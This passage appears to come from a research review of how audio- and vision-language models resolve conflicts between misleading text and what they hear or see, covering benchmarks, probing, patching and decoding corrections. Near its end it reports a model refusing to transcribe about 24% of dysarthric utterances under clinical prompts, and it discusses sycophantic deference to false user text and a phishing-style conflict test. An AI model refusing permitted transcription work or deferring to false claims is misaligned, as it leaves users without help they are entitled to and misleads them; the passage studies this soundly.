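| GPT-4o | 27.1% | 18.0% | 49.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 29.2% | 37.4% | 70.2% | 3.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 85.5% | 87.8% | 84.2% | 59.2% |

The website task imitates phishing, in which an attacker puts a false brand name in the page's code while the screenshot shows something else. Most of the models did better on this task than on the others, but LLaVA-NeXT-7B still followed the code more often than the screenshot.

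Misleading text can reduce accuracy even when the ratio is low. Qwen2-VL-7B's ratio on photographs was only 29.2%, but misleading text cut its accuracy from 85.5% to 50.8%. Some of its wrong answers must have matched neither source, and the ratio leaves these out.

*Tri-PvP* (Piao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models that accept images, audio and text together. Each sample contains three conflicting signals, such as a photograph of a dog, a recording of a cat and a sentence about a sheep. The question doesn't mention seeing, hearing or reading. The image is either a photograph or a written sentence on a white background, and the audio is either a natural sound or a voice stating the answer, which gives four combinations with 2,000 samples each.

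The five models were Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen3-Omni, MiniCPM-o 4.5, Gemma 4 E4B and Gemini 3 Flash. In 18 of the 20 model-combination pairings, following the image was the most common response, frequently in over 60% of samples. Audio alone usually determined less than 10% of answers. Text generally came between the two, so it tended to override sound but not images.

Models were less likely to follow an image when it showed text instead of a scene, but more likely to follow audio when it contained speech instead of natural sounds. When the audio was a spoken statement, Qwen2.5-Omni followed a photograph in 49.7% of samples but a picture of a sentence in only 12.7%. When the image was a photograph, Gemma 4 followed natural sounds in 0.9% of samples and spoken statements in 25.4%. Piao and colleagues suggest that this reflects how the encoders are trained, since many audio encoders learn mainly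 to recover words from speech. If so, part of the apparent bias against audio is a weakness with sounds other than speech.

Piao and colleagues also varied the input order for two of the models. Qwen2.5-Omni gave more weight to whatever came last before the question. When all three sources were statements, it followed the text in 3.4% of samples with the text first and in 20.1% with the text last. Gemma 4 had no consistent preference for a position. Averaged over all orders, the image remained the strongest single source for both models.

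Models probably followed the image over the text more often in Tri-PvP than in many of the tests by Deng and colleagues because the Tri-PvP images were easier to interpret. Piao and colleagues chose categories that are easy to tell apart and checked every photograph by hand, whereas Deng and colleagues included mathematical figures. The two studies also tested different models, so the comparison can't show whether the difference in images or in models matters more.

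### Why the rates differ so much

The task matters, as models that appear in several benchmarks show most clearly. Qwen2-Audio followed the text in 63% of ALME's conflicts, while false text in MCR-Bench overturned 98% of its correct answers about sounds. GPT-4o's rates differ even more, at 23% for spoken words and 95% for emotion. Models seem to get stronger evidence from speech about which words someone said than about how the person felt, so under Bayes' rule text has more influence on their judgements of emotion. Luo and colleagues describe another benchmark, LISTEN, on which many models were close to chance at recognising emotion when the words offered no clue.

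The benchmarks also give models different instructions. ALME tells the model to answer from what it hears, MCR-Bench lets the model decide whether to use the text, and DEAF presents the false description as fact. Changing only the wording moved Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate between 3.8% and 33%. Wording had much less effect on Qwen2-Audio in MCR-Bench. Qwen2-VL-7B's preference for text was 14.2% when Deng and colleagues told it to focus on the image and 16.8% when they told it to focus on the text. An instruction to distrust text can help only if the model is good at following instructions, which may be why it worked best on Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest of the three models.

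Plausibility should also matter, but none of these studies varied it directly. An ALME transcript matches the recording except for one element, and the accurate text around that element makes it more believable. The same is true of the altered captions in Basavaraj and Chandel's tests. Deng and colleagues found that models relied more on text when it was more relevant to the question, while Wang and colleagues found no clear link between a model's errors and the similarity of the text to the recording. Neither relevance nor similarity measures how believable a false claim is. An experimenter could test the effect of plausibility by changing "three cats" to "four cats" in some transcripts and to "four hundred cats" in others.

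Finally, the benchmarks differ in which response they treat as correct. In ALME, the model should follow the recording because the prompt identifies it as the right source. In Tri-PvP, no source is more reliable than another, so the researchers treat pointing out the conflict as the best response. The models rarely did this, although Qwen2.5-Omni pointed out the conflict or declined to answer in 60.1% of samples when all three sources were statements. No other model exceeded 14% in that condition.

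DEAF counts agreement with the prompt as an error, even though a user could have written the description in it. A user who writes that the speaker is an elderly woman may know her, and a model that disagrees because the voice sounds young could be wrong. But if the user wants an independent check of the recording, deferring to the description is a mistake. If a benchmark doesn't specify the source of its text, its results can't distinguish reasonable trust in a user from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right.

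None of these benchmarks has results for a current leading model. The newest commercial model tested is Gemini 3 Flash, from December 2025, in DEAF and Tri-PvP. The text–text comparison in ALME, the best evidence that models handle sound worse than text when sources conflict, covers only Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Later models may well do better, but in DEAF, Gemini 3 Flash was less accurate than Gemini 2.5 Flash on emotion and on speakers at all three levels.

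## Is the evidence lost, or perceived and then overruled?

In one recording from *Beyond Text Following*, an alarm sounds without a break for 23 seconds. The prompt contains the false statement "The sound is not constant" and then asks whether the sound is constant. A model that answers "no" has followed the text, but its answer doesn't show whether it lost the audio evidence or perceived it and then overruled it.

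One account is that the encoder or a later stage loses the relevant detail, so the language model has little besides the text to go on. The other is that the language model has usable information about the alarm and would answer "yes" from the recording alone, but the text influences the answer more.

The two explanations require different fixes. If the model has lost the visual detail before it chooses an answer, changing how it chooses cannot restore that detail, so developers need a better encoder or training that preserves it. If the model perceives the detail but the text overrules it, correcting how the model chooses its answer may be enough.

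Some results fit neither account well. A model can hold information about a sound without having learned to answer questions about it, so it fails even when the prompt contains no misleading text.

### Three ways to look inside a model

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers (32 in Qwen2-Audio). Each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every position in the input, including the positions that hold sound. The model computes the next token from the last layer's hidden state at the final position.

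In probing, researchers leave the model unchanged and train a small classifier to predict a property, such as the speaker's gender, from its hidden states. If the classifier does well on new recordings, the hidden states contain information about that property.

A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, one that tracks the spoken word and one that tracks pitch, and the model computes its answers from the first number alone. A probe could read the pitch, but changing the pitch would never change an answer. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is lost, because a simple classifier can miss information encoded in a more complex form.

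Patching tests whether a hidden state affects the model's answer. Researchers run the model on two inputs, copy a hidden state from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes. Patches at earlier layers are more informative than a patch at the last layer and final position, where the copied state already determines the next token and the patch just transfers the answer.

A third method, often called the logit lens, reads a prediction at every layer. Researchers apply the model's output matrix W, which normally turns the last hidden state into scores for each token, to the hidden state h at an earlier layer l:

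P<sup>(l)</sup> = softmax(W h<sup>(l)</sup>)

The softmax function turns scores into probabilities. Readings from earlier layers can be misleading because training fits W to the last layer, and those earlier layers may represent the same answer differently.

### Removing only the false text

*Beyond Text Following* compares two runs with the same recording, question and answer options. The joint run (J) includes the false text, and the audio-only run (A) leaves it out. In each run, s is the model's log-probability for an option, y<sub>a</sub> is the answer that the audio supports, and y<sub>t</sub> is the answer that the text supports. The margins are:

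M<sub>A</sub> = s<sub>A</sub>(y<sub>a</sub>) − s<sub>A</sub>(y<sub>t</sub>)

M<sub>J</sub> = s<sub>J</sub>(y<sub>a</sub>) − s<sub>J</sub>(y<sub>t</sub>)

A reversal is a case with M<sub>A</sub> > 0 and M<sub>J</sub> < 0, meaning the model favors the audio's answer until the text is added. The study tested five open-weight models on four tasks with 200 conflicts each, three from MCR-Bench and one from the English part of ALME. Qwen2-Audio answered 3.5% of the questions about sounds correctly with the false text and 88.0% without it, and 86.0% of the cases were reversals.

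The table gives averages over the five models. The last column shows the minimum share of errors made with false text that the models did not make without that text. It is calculated from the two columns before the reversals column.

| Task | Correct with false text | Correct with no text | Reversals | Errors that disappear without the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken words | 34.4% | 96.5% | 57.5% | at least 95% |
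| Questions about sounds | 18.2% | 85.0% | 69.3% | at least 82% |
| Vocal sounds | 14.4% | 75.9% | 73.1% | at least 72% |
| Emotion | 5.0% | 48.9% | 56.6% | at least 46% |

Missing evidence can explain few of the errors on spoken words. Lucky guesses make the last column somewhat too high, mainly for the yes-or-no questions about sounds, where a model that detects no sound is still right half the time.

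The reversal count is less reliable for emotion. It exceeds the number of cases the models got right without text, because it compares only two of the seven emotions. A model can rank the true emotion, "fearful", above the text's "sad" but still answer "angry". A model that extracted nothing from the audio and always followed the text would also produce reversals in about half the cases, because it would rank the true emotion above the false one by chance. The rate for emotion is 56.6%, barely above that.

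To find where the two runs diverge, the researchers took conflicts in which the audio-only run was right and the joint run was wrong, and patched hidden states from the first into the second. At the final position before the answer, the patch restored the correct answer in 98% of cases for questions about sounds, 88% for spoken words, 86% for vocal sounds and 50% for emotion. Patches at the positions that hold the sound never restored it, but this is little evidence about perception. In the study's example prompt, the sound comes before the text, and these models process each position using only earlier ones, so the hidden states for the sound should be identical in both runs.

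In a control experiment with Qwen2-Audio on questions about sounds, patching in hidden states from a different recording worked in 107 of 110 cases when the two recordings had the same correct answer, and in none of 90 when the answers differed. The patched state therefore seems to carry a decision, such as "yes", rather than evidence from a particular recording.

Probes provide better evidence that the model's hidden states still encode the sound in the joint run. In the last eight layers of Qwen2-Audio, a probe identified the true vocal sound in about 91% of joint-run states, as often as in the audio-only run. But a probe trained on the audio-only run and applied to the joint run was right only 9% of the time, down from 79% in the first eight layers. Guessing among the six possible sounds would give about 17%, so the part of the hidden state that normally indicates the heard sound presumably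 indicates the text's answer in the joint run. These results cover one model and one task.

### A correction from the audio-only run

The same study turns the comparison into a repair called Gated Audio Counterfactual Logit Correction (GACL), which needs no training of the model:

1. Run the model with the text and again without it.
2. If both runs give the same answer, or the audio-only run gives no valid answer, keep the joint run's scores.
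3. If they differ, measure how far the audio-only answer leads the next-best option in its own run. Divide that lead by a threshold τ and cap the result at 1. This is the reliability R.
4. Multiply R by a strength setting λ and cap the result at 1 to get α.
5. Move the joint scores towards the audio-only scores by the fraction α: s = s<sub>J</sub> + α(s<sub>A</sub> − s<sub>J</sub>).

The preference switches from the text's answer to the audio's answer if α exceeds |M<sub>J</sub>| / (M<sub>A</sub> + |M<sub>J</sub>|). In an invented example, the audio's answer is right and leads by 3 in the audio-only run, but the text's answer leads by 2 in the joint run. The threshold is 2/5, so an α of 0.5 is enough to switch the preference. If the text's answer led by 6 in the joint run, the threshold would be 6/9, and an α of 0.5 would be too small.

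With settings tuned for each model and task, the correction raised accuracy on conflicts by an average of 45.8 points and lowered accuracy by 2.1 points when the text was true. Switching completely to the audio-only run raised accuracy on conflicts by 66.5 points but lowered accuracy with true text by 13.3 points, and by 45 points for Voxtral on vocal sounds. The second run nearly doubled the computing time, from 0.15 to 0.28 seconds per question in one test. With fixed default settings, the method also raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-2B on conflicts between images and text from 43.0% to 83.5%.

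GACL can't improve the models' audio perception, so its success supports the account in which text overrides usable evidence. It helped far less on emotion, which the models perceive poorly from audio, with a gain of 8.9 points compared with an average of 52.6 on the other tasks. However, the correction takes the right answer from a separate run, so it doesn't prove that the joint run had computed that answer before the text overrode it.

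The correction ignores how reliable the text is. In the earlier example of the dictated dose, the sound favoured "fifteen" by 4 to 1, but "fifty" was the better answer because the note was right 95% of the time. With λ at its default of 0.5, GACL would leave "fifty" in place. With λ at 1.25 and τ at 0.5, the tuned values for Qwen2-Audio on questions about sounds, it would switch to "fifteen" and be wrong in about five out of six such cases.

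### Where the text takes over

Vision researchers have looked for the moment at which text displaces the image. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong*, built 5,969 questions about images, each with one true and one false passage. They used the logit lens to follow the log-odds between the answer that the image supports and the answer that the passage supports:

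log [P<sup>(l)</sup>(image's answer) / P<sup>(l)</sup>(text's answer)]

A positive value favours the image. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, the average was positive in the early and middle layers whether the final answer was right or wrong. When the model's answer followed the false passage, the average turned negative in the late layers.

The paper emphasises that predictions shifted towards the text in 85% of the failures and towards the image in 89% of the conflicts that the model got right. That pattern partly follows from how failures are defined. A failure ends with the text's answer, so any model that starts near neutral must shift towards the text. The positive values in the middle layers are more informative, since they suggest that the model had useful visual evidence.

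The team kept only the questions that a model answered correctly five times out of five with the true passage, to exclude those it couldn't answer. If that passage contained the answer, a model could pass this filter without using the image. Asking the same questions without a passage would have been a better filter.

Their fix, Conflict-Aware Layer Reference Decoding (CALRD), finds the layer where the prediction changes most sharply and takes that layer's top answer. It then checks how much of that answer's probability remains at the last layer. If "red" has a probability of 0.8 at the earlier layer and 0.2 at the last, a quarter remains. The earlier layer then gets a weight of 0.8 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.6, and the last layer gets 0.4. The calculation doesn't identify which answer came from the image, so the method can also restore an early mistake that later layers had corrected.

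Across five vision-language models and two sets of conflicts, CALRD improved accuracy by 1.8 to 9.4 points. For LLaVA-1.6, accuracy on the team's own questions rose from 42.4% to 49.5%, which removed about an eighth of the errors. Some of the remaining errors were on questions the model couldn't answer reliably even with a true passage, but the modest gain doesn't show how often the model had a correct answer that could be recovered.

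The logit lens may not give equally clear readings for all audio models. In *Beyond Text Following*, corrections based on the logit lens rescued 1.1% of the cases for Voxtral on vocal sounds, while corrections based on the two runs' final scores rescued 93.2%. For Qwen2-Audio on the same task, the two methods did about equally well.

Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026), in *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, traced how a false claim about a voice reaches the answer. When the text misdescribed the speaker's emotion, gender or sarcasm, six models followed it in 78% of cases on average. In Qwen2-Audio, a probe identified the speaker's gender perfectly from the encoder's layer 13 onward and again after the projector, so this information reaches the language model. This doesn't establish that information about emotion does too.

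The team next estimated how strongly each part of the input affected the answer. Their method, attribution patching, uses the model's gradients to approximate the effects of many separate patches. The text contributed about 18 times as much as the audio. Amplifying the audio's hidden states did not help, and amplifying them to five times their normal strength reduced the model's score on a basic check from 100% to 10%.

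Blocking the text worked better, but only when the team blocked it from more than the answer position. They used attention knockout, which stops chosen positions from drawing information from others. When they cut only the link between the false claim and the answer position, accuracy stayed at 0% on emotion and rose from 6.7% to 8.3% on gender. When they stopped every position after the claim from drawing on it, accuracy rose to 53.3% on emotion and 71.7% on gender. Apparently, the question and options have already picked up information from the claim by the time the model answers. The broader block also lowered the score on the basic check from 100% to 36.7% for emotion and 80% for gender.

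The patching results in *Beyond Text Following* fit this route. Replacing the hidden states of the false text restored the right answer at the first layer but not at layer 16, where the claim had already spread to other positions. Replacing the hidden state at the answer position had no effect at the first layer but fully restored the right answer at layer 29.

Banerjee and colleagues also let Qwen2-Audio describe the voice freely while they blocked the claim in layers 10 to 21. The share of descriptions that named the true emotion rose from 0% to 50%, well above the one in eight expected from guessing. For gender, 57% named the true one and 43% the false one, which is little better than guessing. Blocking the claim in all layers raised the share that named the true gender to 70%.

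The paper concludes that knockout works only in free descriptions and that multiple-choice tests may miss such effects. But its table labels the rises to 53.3% and 71.7% as scores on fixed options. The difference in results may come from which positions the team blocked rather than from the answer format.

A separate repair, back-patching, copies late hidden states for the audio into early layers so the model can process them again. *Who Wins the Conflict?* reported a gain of 16 points on spoken words. When Banerjee and colleagues rebuilt the task with different synthetic speech, the method corrected 14 of 300 answers and made 12 correct ones wrong. They take this to suggest that the method depends on its exact settings, and they draw no conclusion from its failure on emotion and gender.

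### Whether the encoder discards the sound

Many audio-language models use the encoder from Whisper, which OpenAI trained to transcribe speech. Two people who say the same sentence should get the same transcript, so this training might teach the encoder to discard information about how each person said it.

*Where Does the Sound Go?* (Jo, Lee et al., 2026) tested the idea by swapping encoders in front of one language model, Qwen3.5-4B. Two came from Whisper. The other three came from systems that compress audio and reconstruct the waveform, so their training rewards keeping every audible detail. If Whisper's training were the main problem, these three should have been better at recognising emotion. But the larger Whisper encoder had an F1 score of 0.46, the smaller one 0.44, and the best of the others 0.40. Size can't explain the result, since the smaller Whisper encoder has about as many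 parameters as two of the other three and far fewer than the third. The encoders also differ in design and training data, so the comparison can't show that Whisper discards nothing.

*Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (Li, Dong and Vesal, 2026) gives more support to the account in which evidence is lost. The study used 4,658 recordings of 51 people holding a hand in ice-cold or warm water. In some recordings they read neutral sentences, so only the voice could reveal pain. In others they stated a pain rating aloud.

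Seven models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored between 48% and 50% on the neutral sentences, where guessing gives 50%. When the speaker stated the rating, the same models scored between 89% and 99.7%. In Qwen2.5-Omni, a probe on the encoder's first block detected pain in the neutral sentences with 74% accuracy for new speakers, and accuracy fell steadily through the later layers. For the spoken ratings, probe accuracy rose to nearly 100% within the encoder and remained at that level. Kimi-Audio showed the same two trends. Both models' encoders started from a version of Whisper.

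These layers may be turning sound into words and losing tone along the way. But much of the pain may not be audible to begin with, since a separate classifier that used 88 standard acoustic measurements reached only 66%.

Evidence can also be lost inside the language model. *Beyond the Transcript* (Peng, Nuchged and Yao, 2026) examined Gemma-4 12B, which has no separate encoder and feeds short stretches of the waveform straight into its language model. Probes for gender, accent, emotion, background scene, pitch and the stressed word did well in early layers, but all became less accurate between layers 10 and 25 of 48, a decline that a better encoder would not prevent.

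### Information that never becomes an answer

Models also fail on properties that remain easy to read. Jo and colleagues compared encoder probes with the full system's answers to multiple-choice questions. The table shows results with the larger Whisper encoder.

| Task | Probe on the encoder | System's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits | 100% | 53% |
| Spoken commands | 98% | 66% |
| Vocal sounds | 88% | 52% |
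| Emotion (CREMA-D recordings) | 59% | 28% |
| Musical instruments (NSynth recordings) | 97% | 14% |

No text contradicts the sound in these questions, so the gaps can't come from misleading context. The information also remained readable in the language model's last layer. To test whether the final step caused the gaps, the team retrained only the part of the output matrix that scores the letters A, B, C and so on, and froze the rest of the system. This changed at most about 26,000 weights and raised accuracy by 30 to 42 points, depending on the encoder.

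The gain is strong evidence that the last hidden state holds the needed information, but it isn't evidence that the system had recognised the sound. Retraining the scores amounts to training a linear classifier on that hidden state, much like a probe. If each option kept the same letter throughout a task, the classifier could link the sound of a flute directly to "C" without the language model connecting that sound with the word "flute".

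Two problems probably contribute to the gaps in the table. With the larger Whisper encoder, the system transcribed speech with an average word error rate of 7%, so it must recognise most spoken digits. Its 53% accuracy on them suggests trouble with the multiple-choice format. The system's training covered transcription, emotion and descriptions of environmental sounds, but no task devoted to naming instruments. Adding the recording to music questions hardly raised accuracy or even lowered it, which suggests that the system had never learned what to call the sounds.

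The same gap appears for pitch in other models. Peng and colleagues found that a probe on an early layer could tell which of two segments had the higher pitch 97.9% of the time for Gemma-4 12B and 88.0% for Qwen2.5-Omni. The models' own answers were right 49.4% and 54.3% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The probe had an easier task, because the researchers gave it each segment's start and end and the difference between the two segments, while the models had to find and compare the segments themselves.

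In the pain study, Li and colleagues directly tested whether models could perceive pitch and loudness. They made two versions of a recording, one with the pitch or loudness raised and one with it lowered, and asked which was higher or louder. Qwen2.5-Omni performed close to chance, although its last layers still contained information about pitch. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 100% right on pitch and 96% on loudness, yet it couldn't detect pain from the same kind of recording.

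Gemini was asked which of two clips by the same speaker was more likely to show pain. Its accuracy rose from 52% to 82% when the researchers added measurements of these cues to the prompt, with explanations, and it scored 89% with the measurements and no audio. The measurements didn't help on single recordings. So Gemini can reason about pain from a description of a voice and can perceive large changes in that voice, but it doesn't combine the two abilities. The natural differences between the clips may also have been too small for it to hear.

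Training can close much of the gap without a new encoder. Peng and colleagues trained LoRA corrections in the layers where probe accuracy had dropped, using 219 hours of audio. Their test questions covered properties of a whole recording, such as emotion or the speaker's gender, and patterns within it, such as which word the speaker stressed. To protect the models' other abilities, they added 16,000 questions about spoken content and penalised each model for departing from its original answers to them.

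| Model | Whole-recording properties, before → after | Patterns within a recording, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 12B | 34.7% → 53.6% | 35.4% → 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 56.7% → 69.5% | 34.0% → 78.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, for comparison | 75.3% | 75.4% |

Accuracy on questions about the words changed by less than one point. To check whether the models were using the voice, the team replaced each recording with a synthetic reading of its transcript. Before training, Qwen2.5-Omni scored only 1.8 points higher on patterns within a recording with the original than with the synthetic reading. After training, the difference was 38.9 points. The model's improvement therefore came mainly from the sound rather than from better guesses based on the words.

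Over the 11 tasks with probes, the models' answers improved by about 27 points on average, while probe accuracy at the last layer improved by 7 points in Gemma and 11 in Qwen2.5-Omni. Training seems to have preserved some information that the models used to lose, but it seems mostly to have taught them to use information they already retained.

### Whether the split follows the task

Models mostly retain spoken words. With no text in the prompt, the five models in *Beyond Text Following* answered 96.5% of the ALME questions correctly, so nearly all their errors with false transcripts are cases where the text overrules usable evidence. Spoken pain ratings likewise become easier to decode as they pass through the encoder.

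Emotion and pain are different. Even without text, the same five models named the right emotion in fewer than half of the recordings. Correcting the models at the answer stage can do little for the recordings they got wrong without text. DEAF's very low emotion scores should therefore not be attributed entirely to text overruling a correctly perceived voice. The test itself may also explain part of the weakness, because the emotion recordings come from *Friends*, where an actor's tone doesn't always make clear which of seven labels is right.

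But some properties of the voice do survive. Qwen2-Audio's language model receives the speaker's gender intact and still follows a false claim about it. Pitch is easy to read in Gemma-4 12B, yet the model can't answer questions about it. What a model has learned to report seems to matter at least as much as how fine the detail is. Models get constant practice at turning sounds into words through transcription, but few get comparable practice at describing a voice. The gains from 219 hours of training support this explanation, since the models already had much of what they needed.

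All the evidence from inside the models comes from open-weight systems, because probing and patching require access to hidden states. For a commercial model, a developer can still remove the text and ask again. If the answer becomes correct, the text was the problem in that case. If it stays wrong, the developer can't tell whether the model lost the detail or never learned to report it.

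## What does training on helpful context do to speech recognition?

Audio-language models learn from their training examples how much to rely on context, and in most of those examples the context is correct. A short calculation gives how much an ideal learner would rely on context after training on such examples. Real models train for a limited time and use the same weights for every input, so the calculation's results are predictions that still need to be tested on them.

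### What an ideal learner would acquire

Suppose a model can't hear the dose at all and has only a note with "fifty" to go on. It gives the note's word a probability q, and in training the note is wrong in a share e of cases. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. With two candidate words, that average is:

average loss = −(1 − e) log q − e log(1 − q)

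The loss is lowest when the odds q/(1 − q) equal (1 − e)/e. If 5% of training notes are wrong, the learner therefore comes to trust notes at odds of 19 to 1, and if 1% are wrong, at 99 to 1. If every training note is right, the loss keeps falling as q approaches 1, so only complete trust is ideal.

When the model also receives audio of the dose, the rule for combining sound and context multiplies these odds by the odds from the sound. If the sound favours "fifteen" by 99 to 1, a model trained with 1% wrong notes gives "fifteen" and "fifty" equal odds. A model trained without any wrong notes writes "fifty", however clear the speech is. This problem doesn't show up in its training loss, because no training example contains a wrong note.

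Training on context that is always right may also leave a model less able to recognize words from audio. Each training example raises the log-odds of the correct word in proportion to the probability the model gives to other words. If the note alone raises the correct word's probability to 0.99, the update is a fiftieth as large as it would be at 0.5, and the model learns almost nothing about how "fifty" sounds.

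An ideal learner trusts the context completely only when it determines the answer. A meeting's topic can be correct in every training example and still leave thousands of words possible, so the learner gives it limited weight. The share e must also be measured among cases that look alike to the model, where it can differ greatly from the overall share.

The audio-language model *SALMONN-2* (2026) is trained on recordings paired with word lists. About 30% of the recordings contain rare words, 2.2 on average. Each list contains those words and 25 to 50 random ones, but the developers omit each spoken word with a probability of 0.1 to reduce over-reliance on the list. By these figures, only about one entry in 60 is a word the speaker said. However, random words rarely sound like anything in the recording, so an entry that sounds right is nearly always right. This training therefore does little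 to teach the model to reject "John" on a list when the speaker says "Joan".

Some developers include more unhelpful lists. In *Contextual Biasing for LLM-Based ASR with Hotword Retrieval and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), about half of the lists supplied with training utterances lack the correct word. *BaLEEN* (2026) reports that a recogniser became more robust when its training lists included hard negatives, wrong entries that are easy to confuse with the right one. Only hard negatives raise e in cases where over-biasing is likely.

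Context dropout removes the context from a random share d of the training examples. The average loss becomes:

average loss = d × loss without context + (1 − d) × loss with context

A model can tell whether context is present, so an ideal learner minimises the loss with context and the loss without it separately. The examples without context maintain its ability to recognise speech from sound alone. Dropout doesn't change the remaining examples, so if their context is always right, trusting it completely is still ideal. Context dropout should therefore help a recogniser when context is missing but not when it is wrong. In a real model, some caution learned from examples without context might carry over to examples with it, because both use the same weights.

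### When the history contains the model's own errors

In training, a speech recogniser receives correct transcripts of earlier speech as context, but in use it receives its own transcripts. Guo and colleagues call this mismatch contextual exposure bias. They studied it in a model with a frozen Whisper encoder, a trained projector and the language model Vicuna-7B, which they adapted with LoRA. They trained the model on talks from the TED-LIUM 3 collection.

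The models received one to five earlier utterances as history. In training, this history consisted of either correct transcripts or Whisper's transcripts, and the dropout rate was either 0 or 0.5. Since the recogniser contains Whisper's encoder, Whisper's errors probably resemble its own. The team tested the models on other TED talks and, to measure transfer, on LibriSpeech audiobooks, without further training.

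The most direct way to measure contextual exposure bias is to train a model on correct history, then test it with both correct history and its own transcripts. On LibriSpeech, WER was higher with the model's own transcripts in nine of ten comparisons and equal in the tenth. Without dropout, models that read two to four earlier utterances had WERs of 6.2–6.6% with correct history and 7.4–8.0% with their own transcripts. The model without context had a WER of 7.3%, so errors in the history made context harmful instead of helpful.

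The effect isn't consistent on the TED talks. The models did better with their own transcripts than with correct ones in five of the ten comparisons. An imperfect history shouldn't help more than a perfect one, so other differences between these runs must be at least as large as the effect.

The paper emphasises the results with two earlier utterances and dropout, and the table gives the results for all history lengths. With the model's own transcripts as history, WER on the TED talks was 5.59% after training on correct history, 5.47% after training on Whisper's transcripts, and 5.17% after additional DPO, compared with 7.89% for the model without context. With an irrelevant history, the DPO-trained model's WER rose only to 5.63%.

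| Earlier utterances | Correct history, no dropout | Correct history, dropout | Whisper history, no dropout | Whisper history, dropout | Whisper history, dropout and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.85% | 7.47% | 5.62% | 7.21% | 5.32% |
| 2 | 6.89% | 5.59% | 8.15% | 5.47% | 5.17% |
| 3 | 7.05% | 12.62% | 10.06% | 7.87% | 5.18% |
| 4 | 7.74% | 10.87% | 87.37% | 7.81% | 5.69% |
| 5 | 10.34% | 8.19% | 135.57% | 8.50% | 4.96% |

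Before DPO, only 11 of the 20 models did better than the model without context. With two earlier utterances as context, training on Whisper's transcripts without dropout gave an error rate of 8.15%, so realistic errors in the training history were not enough to make context useful.

The results also vary with history length for no clear reason. With dropout and Whisper's transcripts, WER is 7.21% with one utterance of history, 5.47% with two, and 7.87% with three. Guo and colleagues report no repeated runs or confidence intervals, so chance differences between training runs may account for much of this variation. The 0.12-point advantage of Whisper's transcripts over correct ones in the two-utterance series is far smaller than these differences. Across all history lengths and dropout settings, Whisper's transcripts gave the lower WER in five of ten comparisons on the TED talks and five of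 ten on LibriSpeech.

One possible explanation comes from the ideal learner. If Whisper makes few mistakes on these talks, e is small, and a model learns nearly the same trust from Whisper's transcripts as it would from correct ones.

Part of the improvement over 7.89% may also come from training rather than from context. The team trained only the projector in the first stage, without context, and added the LoRA correction in a second stage. The paper doesn't state whether the model without context also went through the second stage.

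The rates of 87% and 136% must come from outputs with many added words. With irrelevant history, the same two models' WERs fell to 8.80% and 10.74%. The likely cause of the high rates is a feedback loop, in which a model repeats itself in one utterance, receives the repetition as history, and continues it in the next. Irrelevant history, which comes from elsewhere in the test set, would break the loop. No such failure occurred on LibriSpeech.

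### Does dropout teach a model to resist bad context?

A model that relies less on context should lose less accuracy when the history is irrelevant. The table shows the results on the TED talks with two earlier utterances as the history.

| Training | Own history | Irrelevant history | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct history, no dropout | 6.89% | 8.43% | 1.54 points |
| Correct history, dropout | 5.59% | 9.23% | 3.64 points |
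| Whisper history, no dropout | 8.15% | 10.37% | 2.22 points |
| Whisper history, dropout | 5.47% | 7.93% | 2.46 points |
| Whisper history, no dropout, DPO | 5.07% | 6.59% | 1.52 points |
| Whisper history, dropout, DPO | 5.17% | 5.63% | 0.46 points |

The paper prints the 3.64-point increase as 3.46. Without DPO, dropout lowered WER with the model's own history but made irrelevant history more harmful. Across all history lengths, models trained with dropout had higher WER with irrelevant history in seven of ten comparisons, although one of those differences was only 0.02 points.

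These results fit the prediction that dropout doesn't teach resistance to bad context, but they are a weak test of it, because results varied between runs and an irrelevant history doesn't support any particular wrong word. Dropout did make models more stable by preventing the runaway outputs. With Whisper's transcripts, it also lowered WER at every history length above one.

DPO made a larger and more consistent difference. It lowered WER in nine of ten cases and gave the lowest WER under irrelevant history in all ten. According to the abstract, DPO also "yields the smallest degradation" when the history is irrelevant. That is true of the two-utterance results, but the body of the paper reports exceptions. With four earlier utterances and dropout, irrelevant history raised WER by 1.89 points with DPO and by 1.01 points without it.

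The DPO pairs used the model's own faulty transcripts as the worse answers and contained no irrelevant histories. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on the same difficult utterances, which showed the model only the correct transcripts, raised WER in seven of ten cases. Learning which errors to avoid may therefore have mattered more than extra practice on hard speech. DPO also worked without dropout, and the lowest WER on the TED talks, 4.93%, came from a model with four earlier utterances and no dropout.

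The DPO correction is sensitive to how strongly it is applied. Guo and colleagues trained it at full strength but applied it at a quarter strength. At half strength, WER rose to 8.39%, and at five eighths it rose to 53.26%. They seem to have chosen the setting using the same recordings on which they report results, which would make the final figures somewhat optimistic.

However, the benefit of DPO is better supported than the benefit of Whisper's transcripts. The team repeated the DPO stage from the same fine-tuned model with six thresholds for what counts as a difficult utterance. At a quarter strength, the six versions had WERs of 4.97–5.28% with their own history and 5.34–6.00% with irrelevant history, compared with 5.47% and 7.93% before DPO.

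### Clinical descriptions of a speaker

A clinical description of a speaker can always be accurate and still not identify any of the words spoken. Dysarthria is a speech disorder with neurological causes such as Parkinson's disease and cerebral palsy, and speech recognisers make many more errors on dysarthric speech. In *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a profile of each speaker, with the diagnosis, advice on what to expect from such speech, and clinicians' ratings of features such as imprecise consonants.

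Without training, none of the ten models gained much from the profile. The profile changed WER by less than one point in five of them and raised it by 4.9 to 20.2 points in the other five. Gemma-4-12B often treated the recorded speech as a request to itself. With clinical prompts, it refused to transcribe about 24% of the utterances, up from 2.4%, and just over half of the short commands to digital assistants.

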